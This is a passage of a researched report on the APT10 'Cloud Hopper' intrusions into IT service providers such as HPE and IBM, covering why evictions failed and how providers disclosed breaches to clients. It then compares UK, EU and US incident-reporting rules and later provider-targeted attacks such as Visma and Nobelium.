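The Australian intrusion does not fit the two categories well. PwC and BAE Systems expected the group to use RedLeaves first and then bring in PlugX or Quasar for the long term. On 25 April 2017, the intruder in Australia did the reverse, replacing PlugX with RedLeaves on the workstation he relied on most. The ACSC suggested he may have been reacting to the publication of Operation Cloud Hopper three weeks earlier. PwC and BAE Systems had already noticed the group moving away from PlugX, which so many reports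 had linked to China that using it revealed the user's link to China. The two categories are therefore better understood as the group's habits up to early 2017 than as fixed properties of the programs.

CISA judged that the intruders worked mainly by impersonating users with stolen credentials, and left malware on key relay and staging machines to keep a way back in. Even after a client removed every infected file, the intruders could log in with any stolen credentials that still worked, which is one reason evictions so often had to be repeated.

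### Ericsson

Suspected Chinese spies hacked the Swedish company Ericsson five times between 2014 and 2017. One wave came in September 2016, a year after Ericsson's security staff had repelled an earlier one, and they traced it to HPE. The staff named their responses after wines and called this one Pinot Noir. Stubbs and colleagues do not say how the other four intrusions began. Several Chinese groups took part in the wider attacks, so APT10 may not have been responsible for all five.

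The provider had been compromised years before, and its client Ericsson could have done nothing about that. Ericsson was an obvious target for a Chinese intelligence service because it was competing with the Chinese company Huawei to build 5G mobile networks.

Inside Ericsson, the intruders searched for documents containing certain strings of characters, so somebody had probably told them what to look for. What they took is less clear. They sometimes seemed to want project management information, such as schedules, which could help a competitor judge when a rival's product would be ready. On another occasion they went after product manuals, some of which were already public. They may have been filling gaps in a collection, or may not have known what they had found.

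The intruders also altered logs and deleted files to avoid being noticed. Some of their malware carried digital certificates stolen from big technology companies. Software makers sign their programs with certificates so that computers can check where the programs came from, and a stolen certificate makes malicious code look like that company's product. These tactics would have weakened two checks that might have caught the intruders at earlier stages: reviews of new programs and reviews of logs.

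Stubbs and colleagues do not describe how the stolen files left Ericsson. HPE investigated the case under the codename Oculus. Ericsson could not always tell what the intruders were looking for.

In its statement, Ericsson acknowledged attacks on its enterprise network but declined to comment on specific incidents. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its infrastructure in a successful attack on a customer. This leaves open whether the intruders stole Ericsson's own data. The assurance still matters because Ericsson is also a supplier, and an intruder who had come in through HPE might have tried to go on into the phone companies that buy from Ericsson. Pär Gunnarsson, Ericsson's chief security officer, told the reporters that every industry would benefit from more transparency on these issues.

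## Why the intruders stayed for years and returned after eviction

When Ericsson traced its intruders to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in September 2016, HPE and its predecessor, Hewlett Packard, had been fighting intruders on their own network for about four years. Hewlett Packard first found malicious code in 2012, from infections dating back to at least January 2010. Its security staff tracked the intruders, strengthened the company's defences and carried out a planned eviction, but the intruders returned. Stubbs and colleagues found that this cycle went on for at least five years.

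This history comes from internal documents and ten people with knowledge of the matter, so it has better support than much of what outsiders know about the campaign. It covers intruders in general, but people familiar with the matter told Barry and Volz that APT10 itself had been a serious problem at HPE since at least early 2014.

### An unfinished clean-up and a corporate split

When the FBI warned HPE in 2015 about infected computers, the company was already running three investigations. It merged them into one, called Tripleplay. Separate investigations of the same intruders can interfere with each other, because one team may remove a foothold that another is quietly monitoring.

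According to a presentation to executives in late 2016, the intruders had compromised up to 122 systems that HPE managed and 102 that were due to pass to a new company, DXC Technology. If the two groups did not overlap, nearly half of the compromised systems were about to change owner. The number of systems is a poor guide to how many clients the intruders could reach.

DXC began in April 2017, when HPE's services arm combined with Computer Sciences Corporation, according to CRN's *HPE, IBM Among The MSPs Breached By Chinese Hackers*. Stubbs and colleagues do not describe how HPE and DXC divided the clean-up, but a split would make an eviction harder, because somebody needs the authority to cut off every affected machine in the same hour. One management could give that order before the split, but afterwards each company would have needed the other's cooperation for anything that touched both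 networks.

Companies that separate also tend to keep sharing networks and login systems for a while, because their clients expect the service to continue. An intruder in one company's network can use those links to reach the other's. The people who understand the intrusion may work for one company while the records they need belong to the other. Computer Sciences Corporation was also one of the eight breached providers that Stubbs and colleagues named, so the merger that formed DXC may have joined two networks that both had intruders in them.

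In mid-2017, a chart for senior managers still listed at least six codenamed investigations covering five clients. "Greenxmass" referred to the manufacturer SKF, "Silver Scale" referred to the Brazilian mining company Vale, and two of the investigations concerned the Swiss firm Syngenta. The open investigations show that the company had not finished working out what had happened, although they do not prove that the intruders were still inside.

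### Stolen passwords

The intruders repeatedly stole whole directories of credentials from Hewlett Packard, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees. To shut them out, defenders have to regain control of the machines that store the passwords, then change every password the intruders might hold. If they change the passwords first, the intruders can copy the new ones.

Changing hundreds of employees' passwords in one night is unpleasant but possible, while passwords for the accounts that programs use are harder to change. The pump maker's nightly backup might run under an account whose password a technician typed into a settings file six years ago. If someone changes that password without updating the file, the backups stop, and if the provider uses the same account for 40 clients, they stop for all 40. Staff are strongly tempted to leave such accounts until later, but one administrator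 password that still works may be enough to let the intruders back in.

Stolen passwords also make the clean-up hard to measure. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that APT10 used administrator credentials to take over computers that had no malware on them. If the operators only logged in, copied documents and left, a search for malicious files on those machines would have found nothing. A company that counts infected machines may therefore underestimate how far the intruders got.

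A stolen account database goes out of date as employees leave and passwords expire. The intruder at the Australian construction company copied a full account database in November 2016, but the ACSC found that he ran Mimikatz, a freely available program that extracts login details from a computer's memory, on 8 May 2017. He was probably replacing credentials that had stopped working or adding new ones.

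APT10 seems to have organised this maintenance as a regular job. Kris McConkey of PwC described a "Tuesday team" that came in to check that stolen logins still worked. These routine checks warned the group of any partial clean-up. If a provider reset 30 stolen passwords on a Friday but missed 200 others, the team would know within days that somebody had noticed the intrusion, and the group would still have 200 working logins. PwC and BAE Systems also saw the group regularly test its connections with "ping" and other small network tools.

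### Footholds on machines that nobody watches

PwC and BAE Systems found that APT10 compromised domain controllers and security servers while also putting malware on machines with minor support functions, which administrators were less likely to look at.

The computer that prints visitor badges is an example of the second kind. It holds no secrets, and nobody calls the security team if it runs slowly. Defenders with limited time will reasonably start with the domain controllers, but an intruder who still controls the badge computer can wait for them to finish and then try his old passwords again. The malware on it can also survive a restart, because the group usually installed its programs as scheduled tasks or Windows services, which Windows starts automatically. The group also regularly updated its programs on machines it already controlled.

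The Australian intruder worked in much the same way. Between October and early November 2016, he put PlugX on four ordinary workstations and reinstalled or updated it on the server where he had started. On 4 January 2017, he "parked" part of his operation by pointing the malware's domain name at addresses where he had no working server. The malware stayed on the machines, but a defender watching for connections to known APT10 servers would have seen none. The intruder could reactivate it by changing one entry in a domain record.

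The next activity in the ACSC's timeline came almost 16 weeks later, on 25 April, so a security team that looked for an active intruder in February could have found no one.

### Intruders who could watch the clean-up

Several people familiar with the matter told Barry and Volz that the hackers had gained access to HPE's incident-response team, the staff responsible for getting them out. One said the hackers monitored the team's work and re-entered systems after the team had cleaned them.

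If this is true, it explains the failed evictions better than anything else, because an eviction depends on surprise. The intruders would have learned from the team's files which footholds the company had found, which it had missed and when it planned to act. But the claim rests only on unnamed sources, and "access" might mean anything from one team member's mailbox to the whole investigation. HPE did not confirm the claim, and its spokesman said the company had worked "until we were confident the intruders were eliminated from the systems in question".

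Stubbs and colleagues report that the intruders would take large amounts of data before Hewlett Packard's planned evictions, which offers some indirect support for the idea that the intruders had read the plans. But there are more ordinary explanations. Investigators leave signs when they install monitoring software or examine a server late at night, and the Tuesday team was there to notice changes. The intruders also took data so often that some of these thefts may have come before an eviction by chance.

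Two former employees told Stubbs and colleagues that, during the breach affecting the travel booking company Sabre, Hewlett Packard's management only grudgingly gave its own security staff the access they needed to investigate. Without such access, staff can't remove intruders from every machine. The former employees said managers also cautioned the security staff against telling Sabre everything.

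### Re-entry through a connected network

Even a provider that cleaned all its own machines could lose control of them again through a client. The pump maker's provider, for example, might evict its intruders on a Saturday without warning its clients. The intruders lose the jump server and every account they had stolen there, but they still have a workstation at the pump maker. On Monday one of the provider's technicians connects to that workstation to fix a printer, and the intruders capture his new password. By the end of the day they are back inside the provider and can reach the hospital group.

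The provider may miss the intruders' return because it has just checked its systems and declared them clean. Barry and Volz report a similar failure at HPE, which did not see the hackers re-enter clients' networks even while it was giving those clients the all-clear. An all-clear covers only the machines the company examined, as they were at the time.

Intruders could return through a provider's contractors as well as its clients. Investigators told Barry and Volz that APT10 sometimes broke into providers through their contractors' systems. A thorough eviction would therefore have to cover the provider, its clients and its contractors at about the same time, which no single company had the power to order.

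### The coordinated eviction of early 2017

In early 2017, investigators tried something close to it with several security firms, the infected providers and dozens of victims. Some providers had at first resisted sharing information. People familiar with the matter told Barry and Volz that these providers became more cooperative under pressure from Western governments.

The investigators first put false entries in the calendars of victim companies, so that IT executives appeared to be going out of town for a weekend meeting. This only made sense if the investigators believed that the intruders were reading the calendars and would not expect to be shut out while the IT managers were away.

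The defenders then acted outside the group's usual working hours, abruptly shutting down compromised accounts and isolating infected servers, which gave the intruders little chance to use one foothold to replace another. APT10 mostly kept Chinese office hours. In winter, 10 a.m. in London is 6 p.m. in Tianjin, so European defenders had much of their own working day to act before the group normally returned.

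APT10 soon returned, but investigators said it was now targeting new victims, including financial services companies. This suggests the eviction at least partly worked, since a group with all its old access would have had less reason to look elsewhere. But the people in China could still start again, and the group had long experience of doing so. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it abandoned its malicious domains as early as 2007, after a public report listed them. It did much the same after a security firm published its domains in April 2017, and it also introduced new versions of its malware, so any company relying on the published list was looking for tools the group no longer used.

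The Australian case shows that preparing an eviction carefully can give an intruder more time in the network. The ACSC heard about the infection in March 2017, but the intruder was still installing malware in May. The ACSC does not explain the delay. Investigators may have needed the time to find his footholds, because acting in March could have removed only those they already knew about. In the meantime, he discovered more of the network.

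### IBM

Barry and Volz name IBM as one of the new targets after the 2017 eviction, but say very little is known about what happened there. By then the hackers had become better at hiding and sent their attacks through several layers of anonymous servers.

Bing, Stubbs and Menn (2018) reported earlier, on the day of the US indictment, that intruders had broken into both HPE and IBM several times, for weeks and months at a time, and that IBM had investigated an attack as recently as that summer. IBM had dealt with some infections by installing new hard drives and operating systems. This is expensive, and a company would normally do it only when it no longer trusted itself to find all the malware. Replacing a drive removes everything on the old one, but any stolen password still works until somebody changes it. The reported details all come from unnamed sources, and most come from one person.

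The intrusions began several years earlier if the allegations in a lawsuit that became public in June 2026 are true. William Barlow, IBM's vice president of threat intelligence from 2017 to 2019, alleges that IBM and the telecoms company AT&T concealed breaches from the US government. *IBM, AT&T accused by whistleblower of covering up foreign hacks* (Bleiberg and Anderson, 2026) reports his claim that an internal investigation found more than 50,000 "potential APT 10 hits" between 2013 and 2016. He says another investigation a year later found that attackers had accessed nearly 400 compromised accounts and almost 200 systems in 18 countries.

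The larger number is less alarming than it looks because a "hit" in this kind of investigation is usually a record of one connection to a suspicious address, and malware may try to connect many times a day. Six machines connecting every hour would produce more than 50,000 hits in a year. *IBM accused of data breach cover ups from over a decade ago*, a summary on Paubox's blog, describes a similar figure as more than 56,000 potential breaches, which almost certainly overstates what the investigators counted. The numbers of affected accounts and systems are a better measure of the damage, if Barlow's numbers are right.

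He also alleges that IBM could not investigate further because it had not kept access logs. Without them, a company may know that an intruder used an account but not what the intruder opened with it.

If Barlow is right, the group had already been inside IBM for years before the eviction, so the eviction did not drive it there. The investigators who spoke to Barry and Volz would then have learned of the intrusion late. Paubox reports that, according to the suit, intelligence officials from five allied countries warned IBM in March 2017, which would fit this version. Both accounts could also be partly true if IBM had removed an earlier intrusion and then suffered a new one.

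No court has ruled on these claims. Barlow filed the suit in 2020 under a whistleblower law that could give him a share of any money the government recovers. The US government declined to join the case, which his lawyer says is no indication of its merit. IBM said it was confident that its actions "followed the letter of the law". Barlow also claims that APT10 stole the US Navy's personnel records through IBM's networks. That would make the theft part of the provider campaign, but prosecutors have never alleged this.

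### What the companies said

HPE said it had worked diligently to remove the intruders and protect its customers' information. In 2018 it also said that its "managed services provider business moved to DXC Technology", according to PYMNTS's *IBM, HPE Hack Intended To Gain Access To Clients*. DXC's spokesman told Stubbs and colleagues that neither DXC nor any customer whose systems it controlled had suffered "a material impact" from APT10 since DXC began.

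These statements do not cover the most important period. DXC spoke only about the time after April 2017, by which time most of the known intrusions had already happened. HPE stated in public filings that no security breach had caused it material losses, but a client's product design can be stolen without any loss to the provider.

IBM said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised sensitive corporate data. But if Barlow is right about the missing logs, IBM would have had little evidence either way, so its statement is not very reassuring.

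Several clients gave similar answers. SKF acknowledged the breach and said its investigations had not found that the intruders reached any commercially sensitive information. Sabre said it had lost no traveller data, but would not comment on its other data. Philips, the health technology company, said HPE's services had not involved storing or managing patient data. That statement does not cover anything else HPE held for the company.

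The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, which makes nuclear submarines for the US Navy, said it was "confident that there was no breach of any HII data" through HPE or DXC. Two sources told Stubbs and colleagues that computers at one of its subsidiaries had been connecting to an APT10-controlled server. Both statements may be true, because an infected computer can contact such a server without sending any documents. These clients may well be right that they lost nothing important, but because APT10 usually deleted its copies, a search long afterwards would often have found nothing either way.

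### What the durations show

The published figures measure different things, and some have much better support than others.

| Duration | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three years | Hewlett Packard, from the oldest known infection to the first discovery | Stubbs and colleagues: internal documents and ten people |
| At least five years | Hewlett Packard and its successors, the cycle of eviction and return | Stubbs and colleagues: the same |
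| Weeks and months | Individual breaches of HPE and IBM | Bing and colleagues: one unnamed source |
| 2013 to 2016 | Possible APT10 activity at IBM | Barlow's lawsuit: an untested allegation |
| Eight months | The Australian construction company | ACSC: a government investigation |

Only the first of these figures is clearly a dwell time, and it is a minimum. The ACSC advised the Australian company to keep logs for at least 18 months, which would easily have covered its own case. At Hewlett Packard in 2012, 18 months of logs would not have reached back to January 2010. The five years at Hewlett Packard were not a single unbroken stay, because the company kept removing intruders, who may not always have been the same people.

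All of these figures come from detected intrusions. Providers that stopped an intruder on the first day had little reason to tell a reporter, so the published cases probably overstate how long a typical break-in lasted. Undetected intrusions have no recorded duration, and some may have lasted even longer than the published ones. Luke Dembosky, a former US Justice Department official who advises hacked companies, told Barry and Volz that he would be "shocked" if there were not dozens of firms unaware that APT10 had been, or still was, in their networks. He has a commercial interest in that view, but nobody has the data to disprove it.

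The activity investigators saw looks more like steady collection than waiting for something more valuable to appear. One team checked the passwords, another took data a few days later, and the intruders took what they could before an eviction. Their footholds on unimportant machines show that they meant to return, but anyone who steals documents every month has reason to do that. Neither the footholds nor the long stays prove that the intruders were waiting for something better.

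An intruder's reason for staying may matter little to a young AI developer. An intruder who stays at the developer's IT outsourcer to steal from other clients could still be there when the developer has a model worth stealing.

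## What providers told their clients, and the duties written since

A company usually learns that hackers have broken into its service provider only if the provider tells it, because the provider holds most of the evidence. In the pump maker's logs, an intruder with a stolen login looks like one of the provider's technicians. The provider's jump server logs where the person using the technician's account connected from, and an unfamiliar foreign address there could expose an intruder. The pump maker can't examine that server or its log. It could ask the provider to look, but it has no reason to when the login seems routine.

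The provider's staff may therefore know about a theft long before the client does, and they have to decide whether to disclose it. Stubbs and colleagues found that providers withheld information from hacked clients because they worried about legal liability and bad publicity. Those worries were well founded, since a letter telling the pump maker that its drawings had been stolen could become evidence in a lawsuit, and the pump maker might not renew its contract. Other clients would ask whether they had lost anything too, and the provider might not know. Saying nothing was less risky because a client that had noticed nothing was unlikely to discover the theft on its own.

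Providers can also have a good reason for secrecy, because intruders who read a client's email would see any warning sent there and could prepare for attempts to remove them. That can justify waiting a few weeks or phoning the client's security chief instead of writing, but it doesn't justify telling a client that its systems are clean when nobody knows whether they are.

### Sabre

Sabre runs reservation systems for tens of thousands of hotels and handles air bookings for hundreds of airlines. Investigators told Stubbs and colleagues that a deep intrusion there could have let China track where executives and US officials were travelling. Chinese spies could then have approached them in person, followed them or tried to put tracking software on their devices.

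At least four Hewlett Packard machines, all dedicated to Sabre, were sending data to an outside server in 2015. Two former Hewlett Packard employees described the breach as long-running and hard to fix. One said managers had warned against telling Sabre everything because "limiting knowledge to the customer was key."

Sabre knew that something had happened. It said it had disclosed an incident in 2015 involving servers managed by an unnamed third party, and press reports at the time linked the hackers to the Chinese government without naming Hewlett Packard. The allegation is therefore that the provider limited what Sabre learned, which is harder to prove than a claim that it told Sabre nothing. It rests on the accounts of two unnamed people, at least one of whom was frustrated that managers had not let the security staff do more.

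HPE's spokesman replied that the security of customer data "is always our top priority", which does not answer the allegation. Sabre's denial was more specific but covered only traveller data. Its spokeswoman said an investigation had found no unauthorised access to payment card details or personally identifiable information.

The machines belonged to Sabre's provider, so Sabre's investigators probably needed the provider's help to examine them. If the former employees are telling the truth, Sabre may have reached its conclusion about the traveller data without seeing all the evidence, and it could not easily have known this. The conclusion may well be right anyway.

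### The White Wolf memo

In 2016, HPE's lawyers circulated a memo about an investigation codenamed White Wolf. They called confidentiality "critical" and told staff not to share information about the investigation, its effect on HPE or the company's response with anyone outside the project. Stubbs and colleagues, who quote the memo, add that affected providers often barred their security staff from discussing the intrusions even with colleagues outside the inquiry.

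The memo is weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears. Companies often restrict information about an active investigation, and HPE had a particular reason to do so if the intruders had got into its incident-response team. The quoted passages don't mention clients. Still, under the memo, a security analyst who found a client's files on a hacked server would have needed permission to warn the client, and the department that wrote the memo was also responsible for protecting HPE from lawsuits.

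HPE told some clients. American Airlines told Barry and Volz that HPE had notified it of an incident in 2015, the same year as the discovery at Sabre. HPE staff also privately briefed Huntington Ingalls, whose executives worried about data from its submarine yard. But people familiar with the matter said HPE did not always tell clients the extent of the problem.

Investigators inside and outside government told Barry and Volz that many of the major providers had stonewalled their clients. One investigator compared getting answers to "trying to pin down quicksand". IBM said it had worked individually with clients "who have expressed concerns", but clients that didn't know about the hacking would have had no reason to raise any. HPE's strongest denial concerned its cooperation with government authorities, and a provider can cooperate fully with the FBI without telling its clients much.

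Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Stubbs and colleagues that officials had asked providers to notify their customers, but "we can't force their hand". Officials could have contacted clients directly when they knew who the clients were, but often only the provider knew which clients used a hacked machine.

### Britain's Bill

The British government has come closest to addressing the problem in law. In its policy paper *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), it used Cloud Hopper as a case study and acknowledged that no British rules then covered the cyber security of managed services. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would change this by extending the 2018 regulations to medium and large managed service providers, including foreign firms that provide services in the UK. In *Updating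 the UK's cyber security regulations*, the trade association ADS expects the change to bring around 1,000 providers under the regulations.

A provider would have 24 hours from becoming aware of a significant incident to notify its regulator, the Information Commission, and 72 hours to send a full report. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the provider would then have to work out which customers the incident has probably harmed, give them the relevant details and keep them informed as the incident develops. This is the duty that Manfra lacked in 2019. A client could still wait more than three days to hear anything, because the provider reports to the regulator first, but that is a short delay compared with those in Cloud Hopper.

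The Bill would also cover espionage better than the rules it would replace. Under the 2018 regulations, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, companies must report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of a service. A spy who copies documents through a technician's account takes care not to interrupt the service. The Bill would widen the definition of an incident to include events "capable of having" an adverse effect on a system's operation or security. For digital services such as cloud platforms, regulators would also have to consider whether an incident had compromised the confidentiality of users' data.

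Much will depend on how serious an incident must be before an MSP has to report it, a threshold the government plans to set in secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act). If the threshold counts only data that the provider can prove was stolen, many cases like Cloud Hopper would fall below it, because APT10 usually deleted the copies it had made.

If a provider kept quiet about a breach, its clients could not rely on the regulator to tell them. Under the Bill's rules for essential and digital services, as introduced, the authorities may warn other regulated companies to prevent similar incidents, but they may not pass on confidential information or anything that could harm a regulated company's commercial interests. News of a breach would harm the provider's commercial interests. The authorities could instead inform the public if they judged that to be in the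 public interest.

These rules could also help regulators spot a compromised provider. An operator of an essential service that traced an intrusion to its MSP would have to name the MSP in its report. A regulator that received four such reports about one provider could see the kind of pattern that PwC's investigators found only because they happened to work for several victims.

None of this is in force. The House of Commons gave the Bill its third reading on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament. Business Quarter reports that the two Houses were still exchanging amendments in late November and that the next Lords debate was due on 7 December. Even after the Bill becomes law, the duties on MSPs will not apply until the government has consulted on the secondary legislation and introduced it.

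Business Quarter also reports Exclaimer's concern that genuine breach warnings resemble fraudulent ones, because both ask people to check their accounts and change their passwords. Exclaimer sells business email products, so it has an interest in the problem, but intruders with a provider's credentials might be able to send a fraudulent warning from the provider's own address. Provider and client need to agree in advance on another way to check a warning, such as a phone number that isn't in the email.

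### The European directive

The EU's NIS 2 Directive already covers medium and large MSPs. British ministers included MSPs in their own Bill partly to match it, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Article 23 of the directive gives a provider 24 hours to send the national authorities an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. Each country implements these duties through its own laws, so the details vary.

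The article's duty to notify clients is less demanding. Providers must notify the recipients of their services "where appropriate", and only about significant incidents likely to adversely affect the provision of those services. A ransomware attack that shuts down a client's servers clearly meets that test. A theft through a backup account might not, because the backups keep running. A provider's lawyer could argue in good faith that the provider had to report the theft to the authorities but not to the client.

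### American reporting rules and federal contracts

In the United States, the main new law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). According to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*, it applies to organisations in 16 sectors that the government considers critical, including information technology. Organisations would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

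No one has to report under the law until CISA issues a detailed rule, and CISA has repeatedly missed its target dates. Congress wanted the rule by autumn 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA then aimed for May 2026. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July that the new target was September. On 4 September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, wrote only that the rule "may finally be taking shape".

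The finished rule would still address a different problem from the one Manfra described. Her department already knew about many of the intrusions and wanted providers to tell their clients. CIRCIA would give the government earlier and fuller reports, but it creates no general duty to tell clients.

Federal contracts give the government more leverage because it is the customer. Barry and Volz reported in December 2019 that Homeland Security officials, frustrated by the providers' resistance, were working to revise contracts to require providers to cooperate with future investigations. Since the mid-2010s, the Defense Department has required contractors to report to it within 72 hours any cyber incident affecting certain sensitive but unclassified military information. These terms protect the government's data. A travel company or an AI developer that shares a provider with a federal agency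 gets no direct protection from the agency's contract, although it might benefit if the provider improves security for all its clients.

### Applying the rules to Sabre

The Sabre case happened in 2015, before any of these laws existed, and involved an American provider serving an American client. The comparison below assumes that the same events happened today where each set of rules applies, and that the rules not yet in force had taken effect.

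| Rules | In force? | Must the provider tell an authority? | Must it tell Sabre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bill | No, still in Parliament in late November 2026 | Probably, depending on the threshold | Yes, if the incident is reportable and probably harmed Sabre |
| NIS 2 Directive | Yes, through national laws | Probably | Arguable, if the service kept running |
| CIRCIA | No final rule as of early September 2026 | Probably | No |
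| Defense Department contracts | Yes | Only if the machines held covered military information | No |

The British duty would work well on the basic facts, because the four machines served only Sabre and the provider could not have claimed that it didn't know whose data was leaving. A provider that found a shared machine sending out encrypted archives would have to decide whether to warn all the clients on it or only those whose losses it could confirm.

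The duty would do less to address the former employees' allegations, which concern how much the provider told Sabre about an incident Sabre already knew about. Under the Bill, the provider would initially decide which details were relevant. It could tell Sabre that "an unauthorised party accessed certain servers" without saying how long the intruders had been there or which passwords they had stolen. That notice might satisfy a busy regulator but leave Sabre unable to secure its network.

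Deadlines that start when a provider becomes aware of an incident, as the British 24 hours would, can also give a nervous provider a reason not to look very hard. Investigators find out less, and later, when managers restrict their access, as Hewlett Packard's managers allegedly did. Under the British proposals, fines for serious breaches could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq. Fines that large might outweigh the temptation not to look, but a regulator would first have to discover that the provider had avoided looking.

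### Data-labeling and recruiting firms

An IT outsourcer that runs an AI developer's laptops and servers would clearly fall within the British definition of a managed service if it was large enough. The Bill exempts small and micro enterprises, which broadly means firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. A 15-person AI developer may well hire a local IT company with 20 employees. The UK government says regulators could still designate a small MSP as a "critical supplier", but they could do so only if an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in the UK. A small company with a handful of start-ups as clients would be unlikely to qualify.

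Data-labeling vendors would mostly fall outside the definition whatever their size. A managed service requires both a contract for the ongoing management of the client's IT systems and a connection to those systems. If a labeling firm's workers log in to a developer's website every day to rate answers from an unreleased model, the firm has the connection, but its contract is for ratings, not for managing the developer's IT. The government's examples support this reading, since they exclude firms that sell business advice or software without managing the client's systems.

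Recruiting platforms would usually be outside it too, because a platform that finds an engineer for a developer does not run the developer's network, even if the engineer later does. If a recruiter also sold outsourced IT support and was large enough, it would be covered for the support work.

The other rules lead to much the same result. The European definition of an MSP also requires looking after a client's technology, which a firm does not do by supplying labeled data. Whether CIRCIA covers a labeling firm would depend partly on how broadly CISA defines the information technology sector, but even a firm that had to report would report to CISA, not to the AI developer.

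These vendors do have some duties under other laws. The EU's data protection law requires a firm that processes personal data for a client to tell the client of any breach without undue delay. This could cover the names and recordings of people who took part in a labeling project, but it would not cover a guide to how a developer wants its next model to behave, which could be worth more to a competitor and may contain no personal data.

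Britain also announced on 3 December 2026 that medium and large private businesses would have to report ransomware attacks, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen an Hacker verboten werden* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours. This plan could cover a large labeling firm that the Bill would not, but the firm would report to the government, and it would have nothing to report if a spy copied the guide without demanding money.

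## Later intrusions through service providers, 2018 to 2026

State hackers kept using service providers to reach other organisations after the US indictment of December 2018. None of the best-documented later cases was clearly the work of APT10, and Russian hackers carried out one of them. Charging two members of one group could do little to stop other groups from using the same method.

### Visma

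Visma is a Norwegian company that supplies business software and managed IT services to at least 850,000 customers. Intruders entered its network in August 2018, four months before the indictment but more than a year after PwC and BAE Systems publicly described the method.

The hackers started with one employee's stolen username and password. According to CRN's *The Wipro Breach*, they first used the login on 17 August, came back several times and gained wider privileges on 30 August. They then copied a file of data about Visma's corporate network to a Dropbox account. Visma told the newspaper DN that the hackers had taken the usernames and encrypted passwords of nearly all its roughly 8,500 employees, newsinenglish.no reports, and that they would have needed time to go further. That may be optimistic, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre judged that the intruder at the construction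 company could easily have decrypted the passwords he stole.

The investigators concluded that the hackers wanted Visma's clients' secrets, according to *China hacked Norway's Visma to steal client secrets*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News. A Visma manager acknowledged in the report that some clients were "very interesting for nation states". But Visma says it stopped the intruders before they compromised any client data. If so, Visma noticed within weeks the kind of intrusion that Hewlett Packard had missed for years.

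Visma also let the investigators name it, which few providers in Cloud Hopper would have considered. "We're not the ones who should own the shame," its security manager said in a case study by the security company Recorded Future. The case study is marketing material, and Visma was both a customer and a supplier of Recorded Future, so the study's praise for Visma's response deserves some caution.

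Recorded Future and Rapid7, the two companies that investigated, published their findings in February 2019. Recorded Future's *APT10 Targeted Norwegian MSP and US Companies in Sustained Campaign* described at least three victims between November 2017 and September 2018, including the Norwegian service provider, a US law firm and an international clothing company. It attributed the intrusions to APT10 with "high confidence". The evidence included a backdoor that APT10 had used before and a new variant of the malicious program Trochilus.

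Other analysts disagreed within days. Kris McConkey, whose team at PwC had uncovered Cloud Hopper, said in CyberScoop's *Right country, wrong group* that nothing his team tracked as APT10 overlapped with the new findings. He thought the control servers belonged to APT31, another group linked to China, which Microsoft then called Zirconium. Benjamin Koehl, a Microsoft analyst, agreed that APT10 was not responsible. He said Zirconium had registered more than 50 control domains in the same way over the previous few years.

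Recorded Future stood by its report but pointed to a caveat predicting that researchers would later reclassify part of APT10 as a new group. The company's director of strategic threat development, Priscilla Moriuchi, told CyberScoop that APT10 and APT31 used such similar methods that they might belong to the same Chinese state organisation. Rapid7 said it had only supplied information about the activity and had played no part in identifying the hackers.

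Norway's police security service, the PST, later reached a conclusion closer to McConkey's. While investigating a 2018 attack on the computer network of Norwegian state administration offices, it found that the same actor had "probably" attacked Visma, according to Computer Weekly. It based this finding on similarities in the malware, tools and servers. The PST's head of counter-intelligence, Hanne Blomberg, said that intelligence pointed clearly to APT31 in the attack on the state offices. She said this in a television interview, and the PST's press release did not name the group, according to The Record's *Norway says Chinese group APT31 is behind catastrophic 2018 government hack*.

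APT31 is therefore the better attribution, though the link to Visma takes two steps and the PST called one of them only probable. The attribution matters for the history of this route because, if McConkey and the PST are correct, a second Chinese group was already breaking into providers while APT10 was still doing so.

### Russian hackers and cloud resellers

The clearest case by attackers outside China became public in October 2021. Microsoft's *New activity from Russian actor Nobelium* (Burt, 2021) reported that a group the company called Nobelium was attacking businesses that resell and manage cloud services. The US government had identified the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Nobelium was already known for its 2020 attack on customers of the software company SolarWinds.

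A reseller sells a large cloud company's services to the organisations that use them. The pump maker might buy its email and file storage from Microsoft through a local reseller, which sets up the accounts and fixes problems with them. To do this, the reseller may keep an administrator role in the pump maker's online account. Because that account is on Microsoft's computers, the reseller's staff can log in without a direct link to the pump maker's network and without passing through its firewall.

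Microsoft said Nobelium wanted to use this access to "more easily impersonate an organization's trusted technology partner", according to AP's *Russia-backed hackers are targeting cloud services, Microsoft says*. The hackers got in by ordinary means, sending deceptive emails and trying a few common passwords on many accounts (password spraying).

Microsoft had watched Nobelium's campaign since May 2021. By October it had warned more than 140 resellers and service providers and believed that the hackers had compromised as many as 14, according to ITPro's *Microsoft resellers warned of Nobelium attacks on IT supply chain*. That figure counts only providers, so it doesn't show how many of their clients the hackers entered.

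In the same announcement, Microsoft reported 22,868 Nobelium attacks on 609 customers between 1 July and 19 October, more than the roughly 20,500 it had counted from all state hackers in the previous three years. The attacks on resellers were one part of this wider activity. The total averages about 38 attempts per customer, and the success rate was in the low single digits. Password spraying produces totals like this with little effort, so the 14 compromised providers are the more worrying figure.

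Microsoft said it had found the campaign early, so the episode is better evidence that a second state had chosen to break in through service providers than that this method still gave intruders years of undetected access.

### Silk Typhoon's stolen keys

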